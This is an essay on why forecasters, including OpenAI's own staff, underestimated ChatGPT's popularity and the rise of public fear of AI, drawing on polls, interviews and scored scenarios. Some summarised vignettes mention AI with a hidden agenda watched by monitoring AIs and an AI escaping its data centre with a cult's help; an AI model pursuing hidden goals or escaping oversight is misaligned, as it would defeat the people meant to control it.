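In February 2025 Jonny Spicer published a more systematic assessment, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. Spicer picked out every statement in the scenario's sections on 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction, including vague ones such as "The hype is building". Spicer gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. Spicer also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something with no trend to go on.

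| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Predictions | Mean score implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

Spicer's post gives the overall mean as 1.43 out of 2, slightly higher than the yearly counts imply. It also gives totals of 8 and 6 for rows that add up to 9 and 7. Neither error matters much. More than half the predictions were right, and accuracy fell each year, as expected when each year's predictions build on the last.

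For comparison, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier study of futurists by the research firm Arb. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, as Spicer points out, so the scores are weak evidence of who was the better forecaster.

Spicer scored the predictions in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition and doing a quick web search when unsure. Eli Lifland, a forecaster then working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario, *AI 2027*, commented on the first version but did not check every score. Another careful reader might easily have scored several predictions a point higher or lower.

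Spicer thought two of the predictions were furthest from the truth. One was that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built many new factories. The other was that the hype would fade because chatbots had already gained most of their users. The three predictions that most impressed Spicer were all about money and computing power. One of these was that revenue would cover the cost of training a model within about a year. After skimming the list, Spicer had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society.

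Even that probably overstates how well the scenario dealt with the public's reaction, because Spicer could only score what Kokotajlo had written. The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Hollywood strike did not lower his score, because nothing in the scenario rules them out. A wrong prediction about protests would have lowered it.

When asked under Spicer's post what he would most like to change about his predictions for 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo said he would put less emphasis on video games. He did not mention the lack of opposition to AI, and it did not come up in his conversation with Collier either.

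Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could probably have written an equally accurate scenario, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. This is hard to check, because those people left no dated scenarios to compare with his.

### Other vignettes from 2021

Few others in Kokotajlo's circle wrote anything so detailed about the public. He told Sun that many participants in the workshop had treated it as a fiction exercise, though he warned that his memory of it was rusty. They would write about a day in 2035 when a character talks to her AI husband. A story like that assumes a consumer product exists but doesn't show how many people use it or when they started.

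The best description of a sudden craze comes from a vignette that Katja Grace wrote the same year, though perhaps not at the workshop. In it, a company releases Pepi in 2025, a hand-sized talking disk that looks like an ornamental hockey puck. Pepi watches and listens to everything its owner does and makes suggestions, such as which omelette to order. It has "insane uptake", which Grace compared to the arrival of Facebook and to the weekend when everyone in the street seemed to be hunting for Pokémon. She expected a physical device and set its release three years too late, but she foresaw how quickly people would take up ChatGPT in its first months better than Kokotajlo did.

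Grace's public also becomes suspicious. People increasingly believe that Pepi has its own agenda and might pursue it if given the chance. To guard against this, thousands of other AIs, the Peeperi, watch Pepi and each other and earn rewards for reporting anything that isn't in humans' interest. People generally believe that the Peeperi have bad intentions too, yet nobody in the story protests or gives up their Pepi. This public, which thinks AI is dangerous but keeps using it, is quite close to the American voters who say that AI will probably end humanity but rank other issues higher.

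A commenter on the workshop's LessWrong announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), contributed a short vignette in which AI learns to produce irresistible ideologies on demand. A few people see what is happening and try to filter what they read, but most of society divides into hostile camps and there are small civil wars. The story has no popular product and no general alarm about AI, but it shows that Kokotajlo was not the only one worried about machine-made propaganda.

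Kokotajlo had hoped that others would follow his example, and in September 2021 he gave feedback on one story that did, *AI takeoff story*, in which the world eventually ends. Earlier in the story, Google announces an AI that can write simple business software from a description, and the public is astonished. People then hear nothing more for several months, and most decide it was a publicity stunt. A year later Google adds an improved version to its search engine.

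In the same story, Microsoft accepts enormous costs and delays to develop AI safely. Kokotajlo asked the author why a company that seemed unconcerned in 2021 would do that. He wondered whether AI progress had impressed people so much that they had begun listening to those worried about safety, which is largely what happened in 2023. The author replied that the story had no official explanation.

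## What OpenAI's own staff expected in November 2022

Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and the product's popularity mildly surprised him. Many of his colleagues were much more surprised. They had been using the model for months and knew its strengths and flaws better than anyone outside the company, yet most of their guesses about how many people would use it were at least ten times too low.

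### The bets

The best-known account of what OpenAI's staff expected comes from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's November 2023 article in The Atlantic. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, an employee described a betting pool on how many people might use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000.

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (December 2024) describes a Slack poll in which most employees predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, others replied that this was wildly optimistic. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) puts the guesses in the thousands to tens of thousands and says OpenAI had prepared servers for 100,000 users.

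The three accounts agree fairly well on the typical guess but conflict on the highest. Staff may have held both a betting pool and a poll, and the person who suggested a million may never have placed a bet. Someone may also have confused two figures, since 100,000 is both the top bet in Hao's article and the server capacity in her book. The book does not independently confirm the article, because the article drew on her research for the book, as Willison mentions in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*. The Verge gives no time period for the Slack guesses, so their accuracy is harder to judge.

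ChatGPT had a million registered users after five days, ten times the highest bet reported in The Atlantic and 20 to 100 times the usual guesses in the Slack poll. The bets were on the total after a full week, so they were even further off. At the same average rate of 200,000 new users a day, the total after seven days would have been 1.4 million.

The guesses look more reasonable when compared with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's previous hit. The image generator took about two and a half months to reach a million users, or roughly 93,000 a week at a steady rate. Anyone who expected ChatGPT to grow as fast would have guessed close to 100,000 users in a week.

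*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) quotes Altman as saying in January 2023 that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". That fits the top bet, but he said it in hindsight and was talking about the hype as well as the number of users.

### "Low-key research preview"

OpenAI publicly called the release a "research preview" and internally a "low-key research preview". Staff put the internal phrase on laptop stickers as a joke once ChatGPT was famous. Willison (2025) recalls that Altman, tweeting on launch day, called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the release.

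OpenAI's preparations suggest that the staff meant the modest label sincerely, and didn't choose it just to protect the company from bad reviews. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said in the *Nick Turley* episode of Lenny's Podcast that until the night before the launch OpenAI planned to call it "Chat with GPT-3.5", a deliberately nerdy name for something the staff didn't expect to succeed. His team released it just before the holidays, ten days after deciding to. They planned to look at the data after the holidays and then wind it down. The first version didn't save people's past conversations, which was the first feature users asked for.

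Kahn raises a more cynical possibility, that OpenAI timed the release to help it raise money. The company said the timing was a coincidence. If it had wanted a big launch to impress investors, it would probably have told more of its employees about it.

Staff have given several other reasons for the timing. According to the New York Times report that Willison discussed, OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by competitors. Turley wanted to learn what people would use a chatbot for. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that the aim was to get the servers and software working before GPT-4's release. These reasons are compatible, and none required a large audience.

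### A product that didn't impress its makers

Brockman told Forbes in early 2023 that "none of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT and that nobody had thought it was really useful. Nolan also reported these remarks in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*.

OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on assistants for particular jobs. According to Kahn, it lacked the right data to train expert bots, and the alternatives didn't catch on inside the company. Turley's team had tried a bot that joined meetings and a tool for programmers, but testers kept wanting to use them for other things. In November OpenAI went back to the general chatbot. Brockman described this to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football. He admitted he had been among those who doubted it would work.

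OpenAI staff still had doubts the night before the launch. On the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025), research chief Mark Chen recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked the model ten difficult questions that night. Sutskever found only about five of the answers acceptable, and the team had to decide whether to go ahead.

The staff's recollections of how testers reacted are hard to reconcile. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had paid about 200 people to use the early version, and told Kahn that testers hadn't known what to talk to it about. But in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who pushed for the release, said testers had liked it, and the researcher Liam Fedus said the private test had given the team some confidence. They may have been describing different groups of testers.

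The Verge describes a group of about 50 friends and relatives. Fedus remembered about 10% of them using the chatbot every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. By UBS's estimates for January 2023, ChatGPT's visitors on an average day also came to about 10% of the month's total. The two measures aren't identical, since different people may visit on different days, but the small test seems to have given a fair idea of how often people would use ChatGPT, even though five daily users out of 50 may look like a failure. The test could not show how many strangers would try ChatGPT, because the team had invited everyone in the group.

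Brockman blames his own "prediction error" on GPT-4, which had finished training in about August 2022. Whenever OpenAI has a new model, he said, the staff see only flaws in the previous one and can't imagine anyone wanting it. Chen similarly thought that people who build models get used to their abilities too fast to see them as a newcomer would. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, had told Heaven much the same in 2023, so the company didn't just settle on this explanation years later. Knowing the model well may have made it harder for staff to guess how the public would react.

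Brockman also says he expected GPT-4 to change the world and was wrong only about the earlier model. If so, he was off by only a few months, but nobody can now check what he expected. Schulman made a more modest claim in 2023, that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity".

The staff kept underestimating ChatGPT after the launch. On the first day Turley wondered whether the dashboard counting users was broken. On the second he thought ChatGPT might be a local craze in Japan, and on the third he was sure it would die off. By the fourth day he thought it would change the world. But the podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, remembered that several weeks later Altman told the company's Christmas party the excitement would fade.

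These guesses were all about adoption. On the public's mood, the team expected "total indifference or active contempt", according to The Verge, and worried that people would find harmful ways to use the chatbot. Schulman told Heaven he had underestimated how much people would care about its political leanings. Agarwal said the team had not considered ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available. None of these accounts mentions anyone at OpenAI predicting that a popular chatbot would make the public more afraid of AI. This is weak evidence, since the interviewers mostly asked about ChatGPT's success, but the company does not seem to have forecast public fear any better than outsiders did.

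### What had changed since January

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled partly because so little of the technology was new. Jan Leike, who led the work on making models do what people want, told Heaven that "the same basic models" had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use its models in their own software. Turley said GPT-3.5 had been available for at least six months. Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests didn't differ much from its predecessors'.

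People often credit ChatGPT's success to its training on human feedback. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict how people will rank the chatbot's answers. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training matters because a model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions.

OpenAI had already used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said it had added the trainers' sample dialogues to the InstructGPT data. Fedus said this made a big difference. ChatGPT was better at working out what people meant, and they could correct it in their next message without starting again. Human feedback helps explain why ChatGPT was more useful than GPT-3, but it can't by itself explain the sudden public interest, because InstructGPT was trained in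 the same way and drew little notice outside the field.

Turley gives more weight to price and presentation. He thinks making ChatGPT free and giving it a pleasant interface were among the most important decisions, though the team made them quickly and didn't realize how much they mattered. Rachitsky, in *Inside ChatGPT*, also cites the lack of a waiting list. Turley believes that anyone with access to the API could have built something similar, and that it would have become popular even if the model had been slightly worse.

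Few outside developers could have afforded to run a free chatbot this popular, because they would have had to pay OpenAI for every answer with no income from the site. Altman said each chat cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. Even at one cent per visitor, the 13 million daily visitors that UBS estimated for January would have cost about $4 million a month. OpenAI was also losing heavily, but it had funding from Microsoft.

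### A free chatbot that did not take off

A free website and a chat window were apparently not enough to make a chatbot a hit. The best test is BlenderBot 3, which Meta released on 5 August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT. According to its technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), any adult in the United States could talk to it on a public website. It was about as large as GPT-3 and could search the internet, which ChatGPT could not do at first.

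Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations that users had with BlenderBot 3 in its first 15 weeks and agreed to share. That is about 2,200 a day, while ChatGPT gained 200,000 users a day at the start. The comparison is rough because it leaves out unshared conversations. But even if users shared only one conversation in twenty, BlenderBot 3 would have had about 43,000 a day, far below ChatGPT's count of new users alone.

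| | Free to the public | Chat format | Trained on human rankings to follow instructions | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | No, aimed at developers | No | Yes | Little public notice |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Yes, in the United States | Yes | No | About 2,200 shared conversations a day |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 200,000 new users a day |

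BlenderBot's answers were probably part of the problem. Raters paid by Xu and colleagues judged 17% of a sample of its messages to be bad, usually because the bot had ignored what the person just said or had written nonsense. The bot sent about 12 messages in an average conversation, so a typical user would have seen about two bad ones.

Meta had also designed BlenderBot mainly for open-ended conversation. On ChatGPT's first day, according to Kahn, people got it to debug software, write a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, draft a *Seinfeld* script and do their homework. These uses gave them a reason to come back and something to show their friends. The free access and chat format that Turley cited probably mattered a great deal, but only because the model could do things people wanted.

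Other earlier chatbots provide less evidence of demand. Google's researchers published papers on two, Meena and LaMDA, but the company didn't release either chatbot, so the public couldn't use them. According to The Verge, OpenAI showed a chatbot at a Microsoft conference in 2022 and attracted almost no interest, which suggests that watching a demonstration interests people less than trying a chatbot themselves.

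Meta briefly released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but took it offline shortly before ChatGPT's launch because it had produced false research. ChatGPT also made things up, but people were more forgiving. Agarwal suggested a reason when she told Heaven that a factual mistake matters much more in a search engine than in a "playful chatbot". ChatGPT may have benefited from being released as a low-key research preview that promised little.

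The Chinese chatbot market that Kokotajlo learned about in 2021 already had 10 million active users, but some of OpenAI's staff had thought of chatbots as an unimportant area with no successful precedents. BlenderBot, Galactica and OpenAI's own demonstration were more familiar examples, and all three suggested a small audience.

ChatGPT also had better timing than BlenderBot. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 and increased interest in AI that autumn. There are too few cases to tell how much of ChatGPT's success came from timing and how much from the product itself. Chance may also have played a part, as it does in experiments on which songs become hits. Leike said "We don't know" when Heaven asked him, three months after the launch, what was driving ChatGPT's popularity.

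## Why the public reaction was underpredicted

OpenAI's staff underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Most earlier forecasters either hadn't imagined such a product or thought it would matter less than it did. Most also failed to predict that Americans would become much more worried about AI within months. Forecasters may have underestimated the number of users because they found chatbots boring, and the fear because they thought people ignore distant dangers.

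### Sleepwalk bias

More than six years before ChatGPT came out, the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avert them. Karl Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to fail to prevent a revolution. Others predicted that natural resources would run out, or that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because their programs stored years as two digits. Schubert thought most of these predictions could have come true if people had done nothing. He called the mistake sleepwalk bias because the forecaster assumes everyone will sleepwalk into the disaster.

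Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend takes less thought than working out how people will act to stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what someone would bet on, whereas a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. Warnings are easy to ignore because everyone knows that somebody will probably act. Anyone who wants to get others to act therefore has a reason to leave out the condition and predict doom, even though the prediction will turn out false if people respond and prevent it.

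Readers replied with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into. In the summer of 1914, diplomats had more than a month to settle a crisis but failed to prevent a world war. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders took risks because they assumed that central banks had learned how to prevent recessions.

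Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than forecasters expect. He listed conditions that make it more likely, such as a disaster that arrives too fast, one that is hard to see coming, or one in which each country would rather leave the sacrifices to others. He mentioned AGI as a danger that might be hard to see coming.

Examples can't show how common the bias is, because failed prophecies and catastrophes are both memorable. One reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions, which nobody in the discussion had.

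Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes a 2022 exchange that comes closer to a test. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had written a story set in the coming decades in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and another AI tries to escape from its data centre with the help of a cult. In the story, people forget such news as quickly as an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam. Schubert objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect many more after one spill, but that harm from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them much more. Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert.

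Of the six cases, sleepwalk bias fits Yudkowsky best. He expected institutions to go on failing even after a disaster, and as a campaigner he had the motive for gloom that Schubert described. But he also argued from the smoke experiments rather than just extending a trend. The bias fits the others less well. Alexander expected a panicky response to even a small scare over an engineered disease. Stanford's 2016 panel thought pressure for tougher regulation was probably inevitable, and Kokotajlo's scenario has a popular movement against propaganda. These forecasters expected people to react to threats, but didn't foresee how people would react to advanced AI. The bias fits De Garis least, since he expected a world war.

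JWS, a commenter on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, offered a more local explanation. Many people in the Bay Area circle that wrote about AI risk were libertarians with a low opinion of governments, so they assumed that governments would do nothing. They also tended to avoid politics. This probably describes some of Yudkowsky's readers, but it mainly concerns their view of government, and a person can distrust governments and still expect voters to be frightened.

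Schubert's argument is also about action, and so far the public has worried much more than it has acted. A 2016 prediction that the world would not stop the development of powerful AI would have been right up to now.

### Hits are hard to predict

Some of the failure to foresee ChatGPT's popularity may have been unavoidable. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) investigated why experts so often fail to predict which songs, films and books will be hits. This is hard to study in real life because nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit song would be a hit again.

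The researchers therefore built a website where several histories could unfold separately. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

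The team ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each person. The second time, people who could see the counts got a single column with the most popular songs at the top, which made other people's choices easier to notice.

The team measured unpredictability by taking each song's share of all downloads in each of the eight worlds and averaging the differences between all 28 pairs of worlds. For example, a song with a 2% share in one world and 6% in another has a difference of four percentage points. If quality alone decided success, the differences would be close to zero.

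In both versions, success was more unequal and less predictable when people could see the download counts, and both effects were stronger with the ranked column. The team measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Measured by share of downloads, the best songs were the most unpredictable, because a good song might be a modest success in one world and a huge hit in another.

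Salganik and colleagues concluded that when people copy one another, no amount of skill or information can make outcomes fully predictable, so the experts' failures are not due to incompetence. They also noted that a hit looks predictable in hindsight because everyone seems to agree about it.

The team expected social influence to be much stronger in the real world, with its advertising and news coverage, than on their website. ChatGPT's first users shared screenshots of their conversations, which are far more persuasive than a download count. If events had gone differently, ChatGPT could plausibly have had five million users in January 2023, or another company's chatbot could have been the hit.

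But songs are a loose comparison. A listener loses little by swapping one unknown song for another, whereas ChatGPT was much more useful than BlenderBot, and its user base kept growing for years. The experiment bears mainly on which product takes off and how fast. Anyone could have predicted that a few of the 48 songs would get a disproportionate share of downloads without knowing which ones. Similarly, Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would be popular, but not that one launch would be a sensation.

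Unpredictability also only partly excuses OpenAI's staff. If nobody can tell in advance whether a product will be a modest success or a runaway hit, the sensible forecast is a very wide range. The staff guessed low, and some even called a million users wildly optimistic.

Fear may spread in the same way, though the experiment did not test this directly. Hinton's warning made it easier for other scientists to speak, and each signature on the extinction statement made the next one less embarrassing. If fear does spread this way, luck may have decided whether widespread alarm came in spring 2023 or a year later.

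### Milestones that left the public unmoved

Forecasters in the 2010s had seen AI achievements make headlines and change little. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, Watson at *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and AlphaGo at Go in 2016. GPT-3 wrote fluent essays in 2020. Yudkowsky expected the public to see the next breakthrough as more of the same, and Alexander thought people would find a reason to dismiss whatever AI did.

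This was reasonable, but it didn't justify much confidence. Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting estimate for a forecaster who knows nothing except the record. If something hasn't happened on any of *n* occasions, the chance that it happens on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). After four milestones without a strong public reaction, the chance that the fifth would produce one was 1/6, or about 17%. The chance that none of the next *m* milestones would produce one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is 5/10 for five more milestones. So on this record alone, a forecaster in 2021 should have given even odds that at least one of the next five would produce a strong public reaction.

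The rule treats all milestones alike, and its result depends on which ones the forecaster counts. With ten uneventful milestones instead of four, the chance of a reaction to at least one of the next five falls to about 31%. That is still far from Yudkowsky's flat statement that no fire alarm was coming.

Most people also could not use the earlier milestones themselves when they appeared. They watched Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat champions at games most of them didn't play well, and GPT-3 was at first behind a waiting list. ChatGPT's users could have it do their own homework. A comparison with AI products that ordinary people already used would have been better, but it would not have helped much, because hundreds of millions of people talked to Siri and Alexa without becoming alarmed. Before ChatGPT, the public had rarely been able to use AI that was both impressive and easy to use.

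The record was also less clear than it looked from America. Within days of AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, the South Korean government announced a large AI investment programme. Even in the United States, forecasters mostly judged the public's mood from the lack of protests and headlines. Worry may have risen slowly between Monmouth University's two polls on extinction, in 2015 and January 2023, without anyone measuring it.

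This explanation fits Yudkowsky and Alexander very well. It also fits OpenAI's staff, who had seen GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 grow slowly and worked in a field that regarded chatbots as a dead end. It doesn't fit Kokotajlo, who looked at GPT-3 and predicted insane hype.

### Abilities without customers

Many forecasts covered what AI would be able to do but not who would use it or what it would cost. In Katja Grace's 2016 survey, researchers estimated dates for 32 milestones, none of which was about how many people would use an AI. McKinsey counted the companies adopting AI rather than the people using it. Yudkowsky imagined a small team building AGI in a basement, with no customers.

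Price mattered because a free website can gain users much faster than a paid one. Kokotajlo thought about customers more than most and still expected them to pay. OpenAI's staff knew what the product was and that it would be free, but the head of ChatGPT later said they hadn't realised how much being free mattered.

More recent forecasts support this explanation, because forecasters have continued to underestimate demand while overestimating technical progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a survey in which forecasters expected AI to score 88% on a test of fixing real software bugs by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

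One forecaster made the same two errors in a December 2024 survey run by the group Sage. The forecaster was too optimistic about nearly every technical test but underestimated revenue growth, predicting that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion in a year. It reached about $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low, which would make the error smaller.

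These forecasters were surprised by how much people and businesses would pay for AI that was, by the forecasters' own measures, slightly worse than expected. ChatGPT was already widely known by 2024, so the demand for chatbots can't have surprised them. However, revenue doesn't measure public opinion, and one year's results could be a fluke.

De Garis did imagine the customers. He got the product and the scale of the reaction wrong, but he predicted that using AI would make people worry about where it was heading. Kokotajlo also imagined users in detail, but almost none of them are afraid of AI. Thinking about customers helps a forecaster predict adoption but isn't enough to predict fear.

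### How easily people accept that AI is dangerous

Specialists may also have assumed that the danger of advanced AI was too strange or difficult for ordinary people. Yudkowsky expected any general panic to come from terrible reasoning. In Kokotajlo's scenario, conversations with chatbots unsettle people who already follow AI risk but only entertain everyone else. Stanford's 2016 panel thought that films and misunderstandings would frighten the public and that experts would have to correct them.

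It is easy to understand that people who build something much cleverer than themselves may not be able to control it. Barnett wrote in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that stopping AI from killing everyone is "a natural thing for people to care about". MIRI later admitted that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected.

MIRI's low expectations are understandable, since for years it had mainly argued with AI researchers and academics. To accept its conclusion, the researchers would have had to admit that their own work was dangerous, whereas a retired teacher, for example, has no career to defend. Laypeople were easier to persuade than specialists, but MIRI may have expected them to be harder because it had failed to persuade the specialists.

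The polls show that specialists underestimated how readily the public would agree that AI could be catastrophic. But they do not show how well people understand why AI might become dangerous, because they do not ask respondents to explain. Some people will also say they are concerned about almost anything. A quarter of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity.

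### How the explanations fit the forecasts

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each explanation accounts for what each forecaster missed.

| | Sleepwalk bias | Unpredictable hits | Earlier milestones | Left out products and users | Underrated laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis and Goertzel | No | No | No | Goertzel only | No |
| Institutions and surveyed experts | Little | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
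| Yudkowsky | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alexander | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Kokotajlo | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI's staff | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |

De Garis and Goertzel both expected a public awakening, so their forecasts need little explanation here. The most common problem in the other scenarios is the lack of AI products and users, but that doesn't explain why they left out public fear. To predict that fear, a forecaster also had to believe that ordinary people would draw frightening conclusions from an AI they used themselves. Kokotajlo predicted a popular product but didn't expect people to react to it that way.

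### Was the worry already there?

Forecasters may have had a smaller change in public opinion to predict than it seems. Many Americans were worried about AI well before 2022, and ChatGPT may have revealed that fear rather than created it, by giving journalists and politicians a reason to ask them about it.

Most of the evidence on the level of concern supports this view. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was already about three-quarters as high just after ChatGPT's launch as it was the following August. People had reported this worry in surveys as early as 2015, but few of the forecasters seem to have checked, and some assumed that the public was calm because it was silent.

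The smoke experiment that Yudkowsky cited suggests how this could happen, since uneasy students stayed put when they saw others sitting still. If millions of people had private doubts about AI and never heard anyone else mention them, a popular chatbot and a few famous scientists could have quickly prompted them to voice those doubts, which would make the speed of the change in 2023 less surprising. This remains a guess, because nobody seems to have asked Americans in 2022 how worried they thought other Americans were.

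Existing worry cannot explain the whole change, because the share of people Pew found more concerned than excited rose by 14 points in under eight months. Some people who would earlier have said they were excited, or equally excited and concerned, now said they were more concerned. Roughly speaking, forecasters who ignored the existing worry missed most of the public concern in 2023, but older polls could not have shown them the rise.

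### Will people lose interest?

Even a forecaster who expected the alarm might have expected it to pass. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the best-known account of why public interest fades. Anthony Downs was an American economist writing about the sudden enthusiasm for protecting the environment. He argued that a domestic problem usually leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and then fades from attention even though most of it remains unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

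1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would take away things that many of them enjoy.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. A newer problem takes over.
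5. The problem stays in the background and occasionally returns to the news. Agencies and laws created in the second stage survive, so it gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it.

In 2013, Yudkowsky predicted an extremely fast version of this cycle, with a burst of coverage followed by silence after a week. De Garis similarly wrote that people would get used to a constant threat.

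At first, AI seemed to follow the pattern. Experts had worried for years, and the public became alarmed in spring and summer 2023. Some confidence followed in the autumn, when Britain held a summit on AI safety and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Political scientists who later studied American agencies found that new ones tend to appear at or just after the peak of public concern, and Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that November. Then people learned that a pause could mean giving up useful products, a rising stock market and a lead over China. By late 2024, fear of extinction from AI had fallen in YouGov's polls, and Biden's order lasted until January 2025.

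The pattern broke down when concern about extinction recovered in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) described a backlash that had been growing for some time and was starting to turn violent. By September, politicians of both parties were responding to new warnings, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, was organising a briefing for other senators. Downs allowed for issues to return to the news occasionally, but this second wave of concern was probably larger than the first.

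Downs thought that issues that go through the cycle usually share three features. AI has only the first two, which helps to explain why it has not faded. First, only a minority suffers directly, usually less than 15% of the population. So far, very few Americans say they have lost work or pay to AI. Second, the harm comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI companies are rich, and about half of American adults use chatbots. Third, the issue is no longer exciting. Downs gave the example of race riots, which held public attention only while they were on television every night. AI companies release a more capable model every few months, so reporters always have something new to cover.

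AI also differs from Downs's examples in that the dangers people associate with advanced AI have grown since 2023, because the models have become more capable. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. Critics have objected that he neglected the ways attention can be sustained, and continued advances in a technology seem to be one of them.

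The answer also depends on what counts as interest. Attention from the press and politicians rose, dipped and rose again, while general concern rose once and stayed level. Salience, the importance people give AI compared with other issues, has barely begun to rise. AI has never been a central concern for voters, so it can hardly have faded as one. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI has overtaken guns, climate change and abortion in importance for most voters but remains far down the overall list.

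### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Forecasters now know that the public can react strongly to AI, and some seem to have overcorrected. The forecaster who underestimated AI revenue in December 2024 also somewhat overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll a year later. The actual share was only 1%.

For December 2026, the same forecaster's median was 2%, with a one-in-five chance of 1% or less and a one-in-five chance of 7% or more. Even 2% may prove too high, since the share was usually below half a percent up to July 2026, but the share could have risen after company leaders gave their warnings in September.

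Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expect a much larger change. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) asks about January 2028. The combined estimate was 11.7% when 96 people had made a forecast and 19.3% when 136 had. In Gallup's July 2026 poll, immigration got 12% and the cost of living 11%, so these forecasters expect AI to become one of the country's leading concerns within about 18 months. They may be right if AI takes many jobs or causes a disaster. But three years of growing worry had not produced even a small rise in this percentage, which is one of the points listed against a high estimate.

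Forecasters have overestimated how much people like AI. The forecaster in the Sage survey had seen polling in which optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by about four percentage points. They expected the same at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that pessimists would lead by at least 10 points. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* cites a poll in which voters with negative feelings about AI outnumbered those with positive ones by 20 points, 46% to 26%. The polls asked different questions, so this doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, but several other polls in 2026 also showed pessimists well ahead.

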